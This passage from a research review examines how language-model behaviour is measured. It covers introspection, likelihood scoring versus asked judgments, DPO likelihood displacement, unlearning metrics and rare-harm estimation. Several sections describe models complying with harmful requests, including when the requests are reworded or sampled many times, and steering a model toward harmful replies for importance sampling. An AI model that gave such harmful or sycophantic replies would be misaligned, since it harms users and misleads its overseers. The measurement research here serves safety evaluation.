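Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, repeated the comparison on 21 open models, both base and instruction-tuned, with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. They used 1,048 minimal pairs and eight prompts that called for the answer "1" or "2". For prompts that included both sentences of a pair, they averaged the log-odds over the two orders.

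All the models beat chance with both methods. Those with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better with direct scoring, and the larger ones did better with questions. But the two methods agreed only weakly on individual pairs, with a Cohen's κ of about 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each method were right on 90% of the pairs, for example, they would agree on 82% by chance and on 86.5% with a κ of 0.25, so almost all of the agreement would come from both methods usually being right.

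Even so, a model's answers might follow its own probabilities more closely than other models' probabilities. To test this, Song and colleagues correlated each model's answers with its own margins and with every other model's. Some of the models were trained in the same way from different random starts. If a model can use its own probabilities when it answers, its answers should correlate more strongly with its own margins than with those of a model trained in the same way.

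For the 294 pairs on which the models disagreed, a model's answers predicted its twin's margins about as well as its own. The correlation between answers and margins never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. Leaving out the easy pairs probably lowered these correlations, but it should have made any special access a model has to its own margins easier to see. The result was the same when the models chose the better of two next words in Wikipedia text, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words.

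The answers are more accurate than guesses, so they carry some information about grammar, but that information seems to be common to similar models and not drawn from the model's own scores. The same may be true of answers about dispositions. If a base model answers that an AI assistant would admit a failure, the answer may only reflect what people generally write about AI assistants. A researcher could test whether the answers match the model's own honesty margins better than they match the margins of another model trained on similar text.

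*Looking Inward* (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion about introspection. It found that models fine-tuned to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same facts about that behaviour. Song and colleagues point out that their own models had no such training, and that the earlier experiment did not control for how similar the models were. They also accept that larger, closed models might behave differently. Safety researchers would most like models to report on their sycophancy and their long responses. Even the fine-tuned models had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy (whether a hint or a follow-up question would sway their answers), and they failed to predict several properties of their longer responses.

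### The same pairs scored and judged

Asking models about acceptability works better in more recent results. *FreqBLiMP* regenerates the BLiMP grammar pairs with common, rare and very rare words, and scores each pair in three ways. The first compares the probabilities of the bare sentences. The second compares them after putting "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable." in front of each. The third asks whether each sentence is acceptable and counts the pair as correct if "Yes" gets a larger share of the probability for the good sentence than for the bad one. The model therefore only has to rank the two sentences, which removes the disadvantage that questions had in Hu and Levy's single-sentence test.

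The seven base models averaged 76.8% with bare sentences, 79.7% with the introductory sentence and 76.7% with the question. One small model, Gemma-4-E4B, lowered the question average by scoring 52.9%, close to guessing. The other six averaged about 81% with the question and 77% with bare sentences. A base model that can use the question format may therefore show more knowledge of grammar when asked than through the probabilities it assigns to sentences.

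The table compares three large base models with their instruction-tuned versions, in percent correct.

| Model | Base, bare sentences | Base, question | Tuned, bare sentences | Tuned, question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 77.4 | 81.1 | 58.9 | 88.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75.3 | 82.7 | 76.4 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 76.6 | 85.9 | 75.2 | 87.2 |

The benchmark's developers write that tuning consistently reduces the accuracy of sentence probabilities, but their figures show a large drop for Gemma, a small drop for Qwen and a small rise for Llama. Gemma is unlikely to have lost its knowledge of grammar, since its answers improved. The developers suggest that the probability a tuned model assigns to a bare sentence may reflect dialogue training more than grammar. Comparing scores on honesty pairs before and after instruction tuning carries the same risk, because a lower preference rate could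 simply mean that the tuned model assigns a lower probability to plain narrative.

The methods can also differ on whether accuracy changes. As the words went from common to very rare, six base models' accuracy on a group of pairs testing whether a verb can appear without an object hardly moved with bare sentences (66.6% to 65.0%) but fell from 87.0% to 72.6% with the question. The base Gemma-4-31B showed the opposite pattern on a group of pairs about leaving out a repeated noun. Its accuracy fell from 60.9% to 37.5% with bare sentences but stayed at about 92% with the question.

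The introductory sentence puts this method between scoring the text alone and asking the model to judge it, since the program still scores the text but the prompt describes it as acceptable. This suits grammar tests, which are meant to find out what the model knows. In a disposition test, introducing each reply with "The following reply is honest" would measure whether the model recognises honesty more than whether it behaves honestly, as would asking it to rate the reply's honesty.

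### Sentences that are not in pairs

*Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* finds a clear advantage for models' answers over their log-probabilities. Generics are statements about kinds, such as "Lions have manes". People accept this sentence but reject "Lions are male", although more lions are male than have manes. The researchers tested six instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 84 generics with published human ratings. They asked each model to rate every sentence and measured the average log-probability of the property after the kind, such as "carry malaria" after "Mosquitoes".

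| Measure | Correlation with human ratings, across the six models |
|---|---|
| Average log-probability of the property | 0.39 to 0.46 |
| SLOR, which corrects for word frequency and length | 0.29 to 0.43 |
| The model's own rating | 0.51 to 0.84 |

The researchers suggest this is because the sentences differ in every word. Each sentence's probability then also depends on how common its words are, how long they are and how often people write such statements. People may readily accept "Lions have lungs" but almost never write it. Matched pairs cancel much of this effect, but these sentences are not paired. Ratings also avoid the problem, because the model scores the rating instead of the sentence.

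The probabilities still partly matched human judgments. People accept a generic more readily when the property is distinctive of the kind, as a mane is of lions. For generics that describe a feature, such properties were also more probable in all six models, and the difference was significant in five. The gap between the methods varied across models. For Gemma-2-9B the correlations were 0.46 for log-probability and 0.84 for ratings, while for OLMo-3-7B they were 0.44 and 0.51, a difference too small to mean much with 84 sentences. None of the six is a base model, so much of the advantage of ratings may come from instruction tuning.

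### One question, several measurements

TruthfulQA, the question set on which Askell and colleagues compared scoring rules, shows how much the choice of method can matter for a single model. Its questions invite common misconceptions. A model can be tested by scoring ready-made true and false answers by likelihood, or by having it write an answer that a person or another model judges. In the second method, an answer that commits to nothing counts as truthful because it contains no false claim.

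Suppose the question is what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot, and a base model would continue with these invented probabilities:

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Nothing in particular" | 0.04 |
| Other true replies | 0.26 |
| "They get arthritis" | 0.09 |
| Other false replies | 0.16 |
| Replies that commit to nothing, such as "I have no comment" | 0.45 |

When the test compares the true answer "Nothing in particular" with the false answer "They get arthritis", the model scores the false one as more than twice as likely. When the model writes its own answers, 75% count as truthful, although only 30% state the truth. Both results are correct. They differ because of wording and because the written test counts evasive answers as truthful.

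A researcher could also ask, "Is it true that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis?" If the model gives "No" a probability of 0.5 and "Yes" 0.1, it appears to favour the truth by 5 to 1. But writers often use "Is it true that" to introduce a myth they are about to debunk, so the model may favour "No" whatever the claim. The control is to ask whether it is true that cracking your knuckles is harmless. If the model favours "No" again, it is responding to the form of the question. As with the sycophancy items, comparing the two log-odds separates a general lean towards one answer from the effect of the claim.

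### The letter and the written answer

A model can also appear to give two answers to one multiple-choice question. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the option letter most likely to be the first token of a model's reply with the option the model chose in its written answer. They tested six instruction-tuned models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families on MMLU and on 414 questions about public issues from the polls that Santurkar and colleagues used. They used a fine-tuned classifier to identify the option chosen in each written answer.

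On the opinion questions, the two choices differed 66.2% of the time for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter one. On MMLU, they differed between 9.0% of the time for Mixtral and 51.4% for the smallest Llama 2.

When a model writes its most probable token at each step, the recorded letter can differ from the model's written answer only if some other token outranks all the letters at the start. Suppose the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6, "C" 0.1 and "A" 0.05 as the first token. The program records "C", although the model would rarely begin its reply with that letter. The model instead writes "Sure! The answer is", then gives "A" a probability of 0.7 and answers "A".

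Refusals were a major cause of the mismatch between letter probabilities and written answers. The smallest Llama 2 model refused about half of the opinion questions and every MMLU question about moral scenarios, but its letter probabilities still yielded a choice each time. The prompt also contributed. When it contained a sample question with the answer "C", the largest Llama 2 model's most probable letter was "C" about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

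*Look at the Text*, the follow-up by Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), found that the first-token choice differed from the written answer on 10.2% to 56.8% of MMLU questions in four instruction-tuned models. The highest figure is for Gemma-7B, which usually begins by repeating "Answer:", so its first token doesn't indicate its choice. Reading the letter probabilities at a later token reduced the mismatch only slightly. In the models with the most mismatch, the order of the options affected the written answers less than the first-token choices.

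Neither study tested a base model, and their rates should not be expected to apply to one. Base models have no training in refusing or in opening with "Sure", and according to the follow-up, ranking option probabilities was appropriate for models such as GPT-3, whose written continuations were hard to interpret. The mechanism does apply, because a base model can also put most of its probability on something other than the option letters. Sampling a few dozen continuations shows what it writes instead. A sample answer probably pulls base models toward it too, since Zhao and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-3.

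### Which one to believe

Hu and Levy suggest that a model's string probabilities correspond to competence, the knowledge a speaker has, and that its answers to prompts correspond to performance, how a speaker uses that knowledge on a given occasion. On this view, a wrong answer doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge. The linguist Roni Katzir, whom they quote, rejects the distinction for language models because a model, unlike a person, cannot use extra time and resources to recover from an error. Hu and Levy reply that a model's errors may disappear when the prompt includes examples or lets the model reason first.

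That is a good reason not to treat a failed answer as conclusive, but it doesn't show that string probabilities are a better measure than answers. The tuned Gemma model in FreqBLiMP had poor sentence scores and excellent answers, so likelihood scores can also miss knowledge that a model has. In grammar, where researchers can check the results, neither method is always better. The better one depends on the model's size, its training and whether the test uses matched pairs.

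Wang and colleagues recommend inspecting the text a model writes, because that is what people read when they talk to deployed assistants. This argument is persuasive for assistants but much less so for base models, which few people question directly.

For base models, the evidence best fits the remaining position, that neither method should take priority over the other. The probability of "Yes" after a question is a next-token probability, just like the probability of "failed" in a story. The preceding text differs, and a base model continues each text as the kind of document it resembles. So a base model can score a lie higher in a story and answer "No" when asked whether lying is acceptable, and the two results are consistent.

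The methods still measure different things. Scoring the completions comes closer to measuring a disposition than asking the model which completion is better, because it concerns what the model tends to write. Asking is the right test when the model will be used to judge text, for example to filter documents by answering "Yes" or "No". If the two methods disagree, the average of their results describes neither the stories the model writes nor the verdicts it gives.

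## Does preferring the acceptable completion make the harmful one rare?

A margin compares two texts. Someone deciding whether to release a model usually wants a different number, the chance that it produces any harmful text at all. Suppose a customer asks whether to mix two cleaning products that together give off a toxic gas. A test pair might set "No, that gives off a toxic gas, so use only one" against "Yes, that makes a stronger cleaner, so use both". The harmful text in this pair is one of an enormous number of replies that would lead the customer to mix the products. The absolute probability of harmful text adds them all up. For a prompt x and the set H of all harmful replies,

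P(H | x) = Σ P(y | x), over every reply y in H.

### What the odds in one pair leave out

Call the acceptable text a and the harmful text u, and let s be the share of all the harmful probability that falls on u. Then

P(H | x) = P(a | x) / (odds × s),

where the odds are P(a | x) divided by P(u | x). The margin supplies only the odds. It drops the level of P(a | x), and nothing in the pair reveals s. The table compares two invented models that give the harmful text in the pair exactly the same probability.

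| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the acceptable text | 10⁻¹² | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Probability of the harmful text | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Odds for the acceptable text | 100 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Probability of any harmful reply | 2% | 0.01% |
| Harmful replies expected in a million draws | 20,000 | 100 |

Model 1 has the much stronger preference for the acceptable text but produces 200 times as many harmful replies. Its 2% rate of harmful replies would require about two trillion of them, each as probable as the one in the pair. That many could exist, since a twenty-token reply with five reasonable choices at each token has 95 trillion versions. Model 1 might, for example, strongly prefer safe advice in the careful prose of the test's author but give bad advice in the chatty style it normally uses.

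The probabilities of a and u set limits on the probability of a harmful completion, but the limits are too wide to be useful here. P(H | x) is at least P(u | x) and at most 1 − P(a | x), so for Model 1 it lies between 10⁻¹⁴ and almost 1. Odds of 100 to 1 in favor of a also guarantee that u has a probability below 1%, but u is only one wording of the harmful completion. The same limit would hold for the whole class only if the model wrote almost nothing other than a and u.

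Adding up paraphrases on both sides reduces the effect of s, but the ratio of the two totals still doesn't determine how often a model gives harmful advice. Suppose one model warns the customer in 60% of its replies and gives harmful advice in 2%, so the odds are 30 to 1. Another warns the customer in 0.02% of replies, gives harmful advice in 0.01%, and otherwise changes the subject. The second model's odds are only 2 to 1, and it is useless as an adviser, but it is much less likely to get somebody hurt.

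### Where the probability goes when a margin grows

These examples are invented, but training can move the margin and the level in opposite directions. The clearest evidence comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. DPO rewards a larger margin between the two but sets no target for the probability of either. If the preferred reply falls from 0.10 to 0.01 while the rejected one falls from 0.05 to 0.0001, the odds rise from 2:1 to 100:1, but about 0.14 of the probability has moved from the two replies to other text.

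Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a fall in the preferred reply's probability during such training "likelihood displacement". To keep their test as simple as possible, they used a single prompt with one-word replies in each run. The prompt gives a statement and asks the model whether it agrees. The table shows some of the largest falls during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

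| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of the preferred word | Some words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes" and other spellings of it |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space, "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |

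The fall in the top row is harmless because the probability moved to the same answer spelled differently. In the OLMo row, training a model to say "No" made it more likely to say "Yes", but a test that compared only "No" with "Never" would show an improvement.

Razin and colleagues trace the effect to the way a model scores words. The model scores each token by the inner product of that token's vector with a vector for the text so far. Training on the pair moves the text's vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Imagine that the token vectors lie on a line, with "Never" at −1.5, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at 1. The difference between "No" and "Never" is +0.5, so one step in that direction changes the scores by −0.75 for "Never", −0.5 for "No" and +0.5 for "Yes". "No" gains 0.25 on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains 1.0 on "No". The more alike the two replies are,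 the less their difference reflects what they have in common. Real vectors have thousands of dimensions, and training changes the token vectors too, but the fuller analysis raises the same concern.

The same thing happened with safety training. Razin and colleagues took two instruction-tuned models, sampled two replies to each of a set of unsafe requests, and trained the models to prefer refusals. The models already refused most unsafe requests, so in more than 70% of the pairs both replies were refusals, and a separate model picked the preferred one. Training taught the models to rank one refusal above another, but it lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B, with similar drops on new prompts.

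Training only on the 5% of pairs whose two replies had the least similar internal representations prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. This supports the explanation, since pairs with two replies of the same type tended to have the most similar representations. Razin and colleagues also note that DPO often improves models in ordinary use, so displacement is probably harmless in many cases.

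### Equal margins with different levels

Later work finds displacement in full-length replies and on data outside the training set. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that both the preferred and the rejected replies in a test set became much less likely after DPO. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on displacement.

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured what happens to replies outside the pair. They fine-tuned Pythia-410M, a small base model, then trained it on Anthropic's dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless replies. They compared DPO with several variants, including IPO, which changes the loss function, and their own Gate-DPO, which stops lowering the probability of a rejected reply once it is improbable. The table shows the changes in log-probability.

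| Method | Margin | Preferred replies | Unrelated replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

IPO and Gate-DPO produced the same margin between preferred and rejected replies, but the preferred replies became less likely under one and more likely under the other. DPO had the largest margin even though it made the preferred replies about 150,000 times less likely, because it reduced the likelihood of the rejected replies by an even larger factor. Meanwhile, the model's most probable replies became more likely, by 5.85 log units.

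A 100-token reply loses 11.90 log units if each token becomes about 11% less likely, so a drop of that size could mean only that the model now words its replies differently. The table shows that the margin between two completions doesn't determine how likely either one is, but it doesn't show that the trained models behaved badly.

Pretraining also does not reward a margin, unlike DPO, so a researcher who compares pretraining mixtures, as Tice and colleagues did, has less reason to expect this kind of displacement. But a new mixture can still change how often a model raises a subject, how it words its replies and which of two replies is more likely, all at once, and the margin measures only the last of these.

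### How often models rank the preferred reply higher

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that preference-trained models mostly don't rank preferred replies above rejected ones, though they should at least do that if the training rewards the margin. Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy, which is the same as the preference rate, on pairs of replies that people had ranked.

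Models without preference training, including base models such as GPT-2, Pythia and Mistral-7B, ranked the replies poorly on nearly all of the common preference datasets. Preference-trained models scored below 60%. On the AlpacaFarm dataset, four well-known models scored 53% or 54% after length normalisation and 40% to 42% without it. Preferred replies are usually longer, which would explain why the raw scores fall below the 50% expected from guessing. Llama 2's chat model, one of the four, had a raw score of 40%, but that is weak evidence that it usually writes the worse reply. A model's preference rate, whether low or high, therefore does not reliably show how often it writes harmful text.

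DPO leaves so many rankings wrong because it scores a model by its improvement over a reference model, usually the model as it was before preference training:

loss = −log σ(β × [margin now − margin of the reference model]),

where σ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability and β sets how strongly the training pushes. Suppose the reference model favours the worse reply by 20 nats and β is 0.1. The loss starts at 0.69. When the model favours the worse reply by only 10 nats, the loss is 0.31, less than half of its starting value, but the ranking is still wrong. The ranking changes only when the loss falls below 0.13. If the reference model had favoured the worse reply by 50 nats, the loss would have to fall below 0.007. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B in this way, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of its wrong rankings by the point at which more training began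 to overfit.

Chen and colleagues also compared ranking accuracy with the quality of the model's replies. They measured quality by win rate, the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's reply to a baseline's, using 500 prompts. Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Once the model had moved far enough from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell. They suspect that pushing the margin too far damages the general writing ability the model gained in pretraining.

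Some later researchers accept the measure within those limits. *AMaPO* (2025) uses ranking accuracy to follow training because win rates take a lot of computation, and treats ranking accuracy as a predictor of performance only while the model stays within a certain distance of its starting point. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, claim to prove that only a form of win rate accounts for both which replies people prefer and how common the replies are.

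Win rates have the advantage of being based on text the model actually writes, but they are also comparisons. A model that gives harmful advice in 2% of its replies can still beat a dull baseline 90% of the time.

### The truth ratio in unlearning tests

Research on unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget particular data, has the same difficulty in a setting where researchers know exactly what the model should not produce. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned base models on all of them, then applied unlearning methods to remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. To measure what remains, they compare a true answer with false ones. For a question q,

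truth ratio = [average of P(false answer | q)^(1/length) over five false answers] / P(paraphrased true answer | q)^(1/length).

For example, the paraphrased true answer might be "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction", and a false answer might end in "Romance". Raising each answer's probability to the power 1/length gives its typical probability per token. A low ratio means that the model favours the true answer. With a single false answer, the negative logarithm of the ratio is the margin calculated from per-token means. The test scores a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data.

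Maini and colleagues use a ratio because two models that were not trained on an author can give the same answer different absolute probabilities, for instance if their training started from different random seeds. A ratio also shows when a model no longer repeats the original answer but still favours the true one. They compare the ratios of the unlearned model with those of a model fine-tuned without the authors to be forgotten, and test statistically whether the two sets of values come from the same distribution. The test's p-value is the "forget quality", and a high value means that the test does not detect a difference between the models.

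The truth ratio can improve while the unwanted answer stays likely. Suppose every answer has ten tokens, and the model gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 per token and each false answer 0.5. The truth ratio is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. An unlearning method raises the false answers to 0.8 per token and leaves the true one unchanged. The ratio is now 1, and *GROM* (2026) notes that a value close to 1 is the goal on the data to be forgotten. But the true answer still has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Someone who asked ten times would have about a two in three chance of seeing it at least once in that wording alone.

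The length exponent can also make a strong preference look weak. If a true answer is 1,000 times as likely as a false one, the truth ratio is 0.71 when both are 20 tokens long and 0.84 when both are 40.

The score also depends on which wording of the answer is used. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used a basic unlearning method on 1% of the TOFU data. Forget quality, given as the base-10 logarithm of the p-value, improved from −20.73 to −5.03, where 0 is best. In the examples they print, the model still gave the original answers word for word, including that one author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. When they scored the original answers instead of the paraphrases, forget quality was −31.05. The model still failed the test at −5.03, which is a p-value of about one in 100,000, but it would be a mistake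 to read the improvement as forgetting.

Replacing the ratio with the plain probability of the answer doesn't solve this, since that is the probability of only one wording. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes a case in which unlearning lowered the probability of the original answer from 0.98 to 0.06 and the truth ratio, inverted so that lower values mean more forgetting, from 0.63 to 0.34. The model still revealed the private detail in different words. In terms of the earlier formula, unlearning had lowered s, the share of the unwanted probability that fell on the tested wording.

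### Which measure tells models apart

The truth ratio does better at the narrower task of detecting whether a model has learned certain data. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala et al., 2025) tested 12 unlearning measures on 30 models trained on the TOFU data to be forgotten and 30 that were not. The truth ratio separated the two groups best, with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for the plain probability of the answer.

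They also checked whether a measure's result stays stable after the model is compressed or briefly retrained on the forgotten data. On this test, the truth ratio scored 0.59 out of 1 and plain probability scored 0.65. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) repeated the test with a stricter rule that penalises a measure for changing too much in either direction. The truth ratio again separated the models well (AUC 0.947), but its stability score fell to 0.379, against 0.757 for plain probability.

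*Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) found the reverse in a model that handles images as well as text, where the truth ratio was the most stable measure and plain probability was better at separating the models. Neither measure is better in every case, so a researcher would need to run this kind of check on the models at hand. The two scores also don't measure how often a model would reveal the answer.

### Questions for a margin and questions for a rate

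A relative score is appropriate when the question is a comparison. Researchers can use margins to test whether one pretraining mixture makes a model favour honest replies more strongly than another does, provided that both models score the same pairs. Margins can also show when in training a preference appears, or whether threatening an assistant in a story moves the model towards the lie. A system that picks the best of several ready-made replies needs only their order. In each case, researchers can report the two log-probabilities beside the margin without extra computation. Readers can then tell whether the margin grew because the harmful text became less likely, or whether both texts became less likely and something unknown replaced them.

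Questions about exposure need an absolute probability. If each reply is harmful with probability p, the chance that someone sees at least one harmful reply in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A user who kept trying Model 1, at 2%, would have a better than even chance of getting at least one harmful completion after 35 attempts. With Model 2, at 0.01%, it would take about 6,900. *Leak@k* (2025) criticises unlearning tests for ignoring this build-up, because they look at the single most probable answer or average over separate samples. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024), the most probable answers to one set of questions suggested that unlearning had worked, but for 38% of the questions the upper bound on the expected leakage was above 10%. The true leakage may be lower, but a developer who has to rule out leaks can't ignore the bound.

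Forecasting incidents also requires knowing what people will ask. If 1% of a million daily requests concern mixing cleaning products, and the model gives harmful advice on 0.01% of those, the expected rate is one incident a day. If every request were about cleaning products, the same model would produce a hundred a day. Test sets don't usually contain prompts in the proportions users send them, so even an accurate rate on the test prompts isn't enough to forecast incidents.

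A developer might also set a limit on harmful replies, such as one in 100,000. No margin between an acceptable and a harmful completion can show whether a model meets that limit. Sampling can test a limit this high, because a million replies from a model exactly at the limit would contain about ten harmful ones. If the limit were one in a billion, a million replies would almost certainly contain none, even if the model exceeded the limit tenfold.

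## Can the absolute probability of harmful text be estimated?

The simplest way to estimate how often a model writes harmful text is to sample replies and count. If each reply is harmful with probability p, a researcher who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful reply needs M samples, where

M ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p.

It takes about three million samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million behaviour at least once. Measuring its probability takes many more, because the relative error of the estimate is about one divided by the square root of the number of harmful replies. Reducing the error to 10% takes about 100 harmful replies, or 100 million samples.

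### Upper bounds from samples

Even if none of the sampled replies is harmful, the samples give an upper bound on p, the probability of a harmful reply. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* recommends reporting this bound instead of judging only the single reply a model writes at temperature 0. The researcher draws n replies to one prompt, judges each, and computes the Clopper-Pearson upper bound, which is the largest p reasonably compatible with the number of harmful replies. At 95% confidence, ten harmful replies in 1,024 samples give a bound of about 1.7%, and none give a bound of 0.3%.

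Sampling replies and counting the harmful ones requires no assumptions about the model and no likelihoods. However, the 95% upper bound on p, the probability of a harmful reply, can't fall below about 3/n for n samples, so showing that p is under one in a million takes about three million harmless replies. Each bound also covers only one prompt. If a researcher computes 95% bounds for 100 prompts, on average up to five of them will be too low.

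The paper applied the bounds to 100 harmful requests and three models, including Phi-1.5, which was not instruction-tuned. For the requests it examined in detail, 1,024 sampled replies were on average much more toxic than the reply at temperature 0.

### Lower bounds from listed completions

Likelihood scoring gives a lower bound, because the summed probabilities of listed harmful completions can't exceed the total for all harmful completions. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, use this kind of bound to measure how often models reproduce their training text. Given the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the base model Llama 1 13B continues it word for word with probability 0.1431 when sampling from its 40 most probable tokens at each step. Two near-copies have probabilities of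 0.1477 and 0.0671, so the probability of an exact or near-exact copy is at least the sum of the three, 0.3579.

A passage has too many near-copies to list them all. For a 50-token passage and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion texts differ from the original in at most two tokens. Cooper and colleagues find the probable ones with a version of beam search that keeps the 20 most probable partial texts at each step and extends each by its 40 most probable next tokens. They then add up the probabilities of the finished texts that are close enough to the original. For one passage and Llama 2 7B, the sum was 89% of the probability estimated from 10,000 samples, and the search took about as much computation as drawing 20 samples.

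Memorised text is an unusually easy case because most of the probability falls on a few wordings. Harmful advice has no single original, and its probability spreads over many wordings. In the cleaning-products example, the model that gave harmful replies 2% of the time assigned a probability of 10⁻¹⁴ to the harmful text in the pair. A million harmful replies, each as probable as that one, would have a total probability of only 10⁻⁸.

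Beam search can miss most of the probability even in very short texts. *On the Efficient Marginalization of Probabilistic Sequence Models* (2024) compares it with importance sampling, which reweights samples, on questions about the next few tokens GPT-2 would write. For sequences of four tokens, beam search had a median error of 82%, compared with 13% for importance sampling. *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2022) instead uses a search that keeps enough partial texts to cover a chosen share of the probability. When many continuations are plausible, the search may have to keep nearly all of them.

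### Rare prompts and rare completions

Harmful replies can be rare in two ways, and a test can detect one while missing the other. A hypothetical "leaky" model gives a harmful reply to any prompt once in 10,000 samples, while a "brittle" model always gives a harmful reply to one prompt in 10,000 and never to the rest. If people send random prompts and read one reply to each, both models give harmful replies at the same rate.

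| Test | Harmful replies from the leaky model | Harmful replies from the brittle model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts, 10,000 replies each | About 100 | Usually none |
| 100,000 prompts, one reply each | About 10 | About 10 |

The brittle model passes the million-reply test about 99% of the time, but anyone who finds the bad prompt gets a harmful reply every time.

Real models fall between these extremes. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five instruction-tuned models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests at temperature 0, but with 74.0% at least once in 10,000 samples. The researchers also had another model reword the requests without trying to get round the refusals. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million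 of giving a harmful reply. The highest estimate among 25 rewordings of that request was 19%. Picking the highest of 25 estimates tends to overstate the risk, but direct sampling confirmed that the rewordings rated most harmful led to harmful replies after fewer samples.

### Reweighting samples from a less safe model

Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of a harmful reply to a fixed prompt by importance sampling. They make an altered model that gives harmful replies more often, sample from it, and correct for the alteration. For k samples,

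estimate = (1/k) × Σ [P(y | x) under the original model / P(y | x) under the altered model], over the harmful samples y.

Suppose the only harmful reply has a probability of 0.0001 under the original model and 0.5 under the altered one. About half the samples from the altered model are harmful. Each of these gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, and harmless samples count as 0, so the average is about 0.0001. With 100 samples the error is about 10%, which would take a million samples from the original model. Teacher forcing provides the weights by scoring each sampled reply under both models. The logarithm of the weight is like a margin, but it compares one text under two models instead of two texts under one model.

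The method works badly if the altered model rarely writes some harmful reply that the original model does write. Most runs then miss that reply and produce too low an estimate, while an occasional run includes it and gives it an enormous weight. Angell and colleagues make the altered model by adding, to the original model's internal activations, a vector that pushes it towards harmful replies. They reduce the mismatch between the two models by mixing in the original model's probabilities at each token, or by switching back to the original model after the first few tokens.

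Estimates from 1,000 samples per request generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. This comparison excludes requests for which the 10,000 samples contained nothing harmful, so it provides little evidence about the accuracy of estimates far below 0.0001, some of which are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹².

An automatic judge also limits how small a probability any of these methods can measure. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, a model that produces harmful text once in a million replies will appear to produce it about once in 1,000. Drawing more samples would only give a more precise estimate of how often the judge makes this mistake.

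Newer methods avoid the altered model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model but regularly move their sampling budget to the partial replies that seem most likely to end in the rare event. They report that this is more efficient than plain sampling on safety tasks with small and large models. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) offers a general framework, but its experiments measure the readability of text from a model trained on simple children's stories, not harm.

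### Rare outputs over random inputs

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimates the probability that a random input makes a model output a chosen token. The models always output the most probable next token, so the only randomness is in the input.

Wu and Hilton used transformers with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and code. The inputs were strings of about 20 to 35 tokens, each drawn independently from one of eight sources, such as English words or Python code. They ran 4.3 billion random inputs per source to find the true probabilities, then chose 256 output tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method was limited to 65,536 runs of the model, too few for plain sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

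They tried two kinds of method:

- Importance sampling draws inputs that favour the target token and reweights them. One version changes how often each token appears at each position, using gradients to estimate which tokens raise the target's score. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, replacing one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter together.
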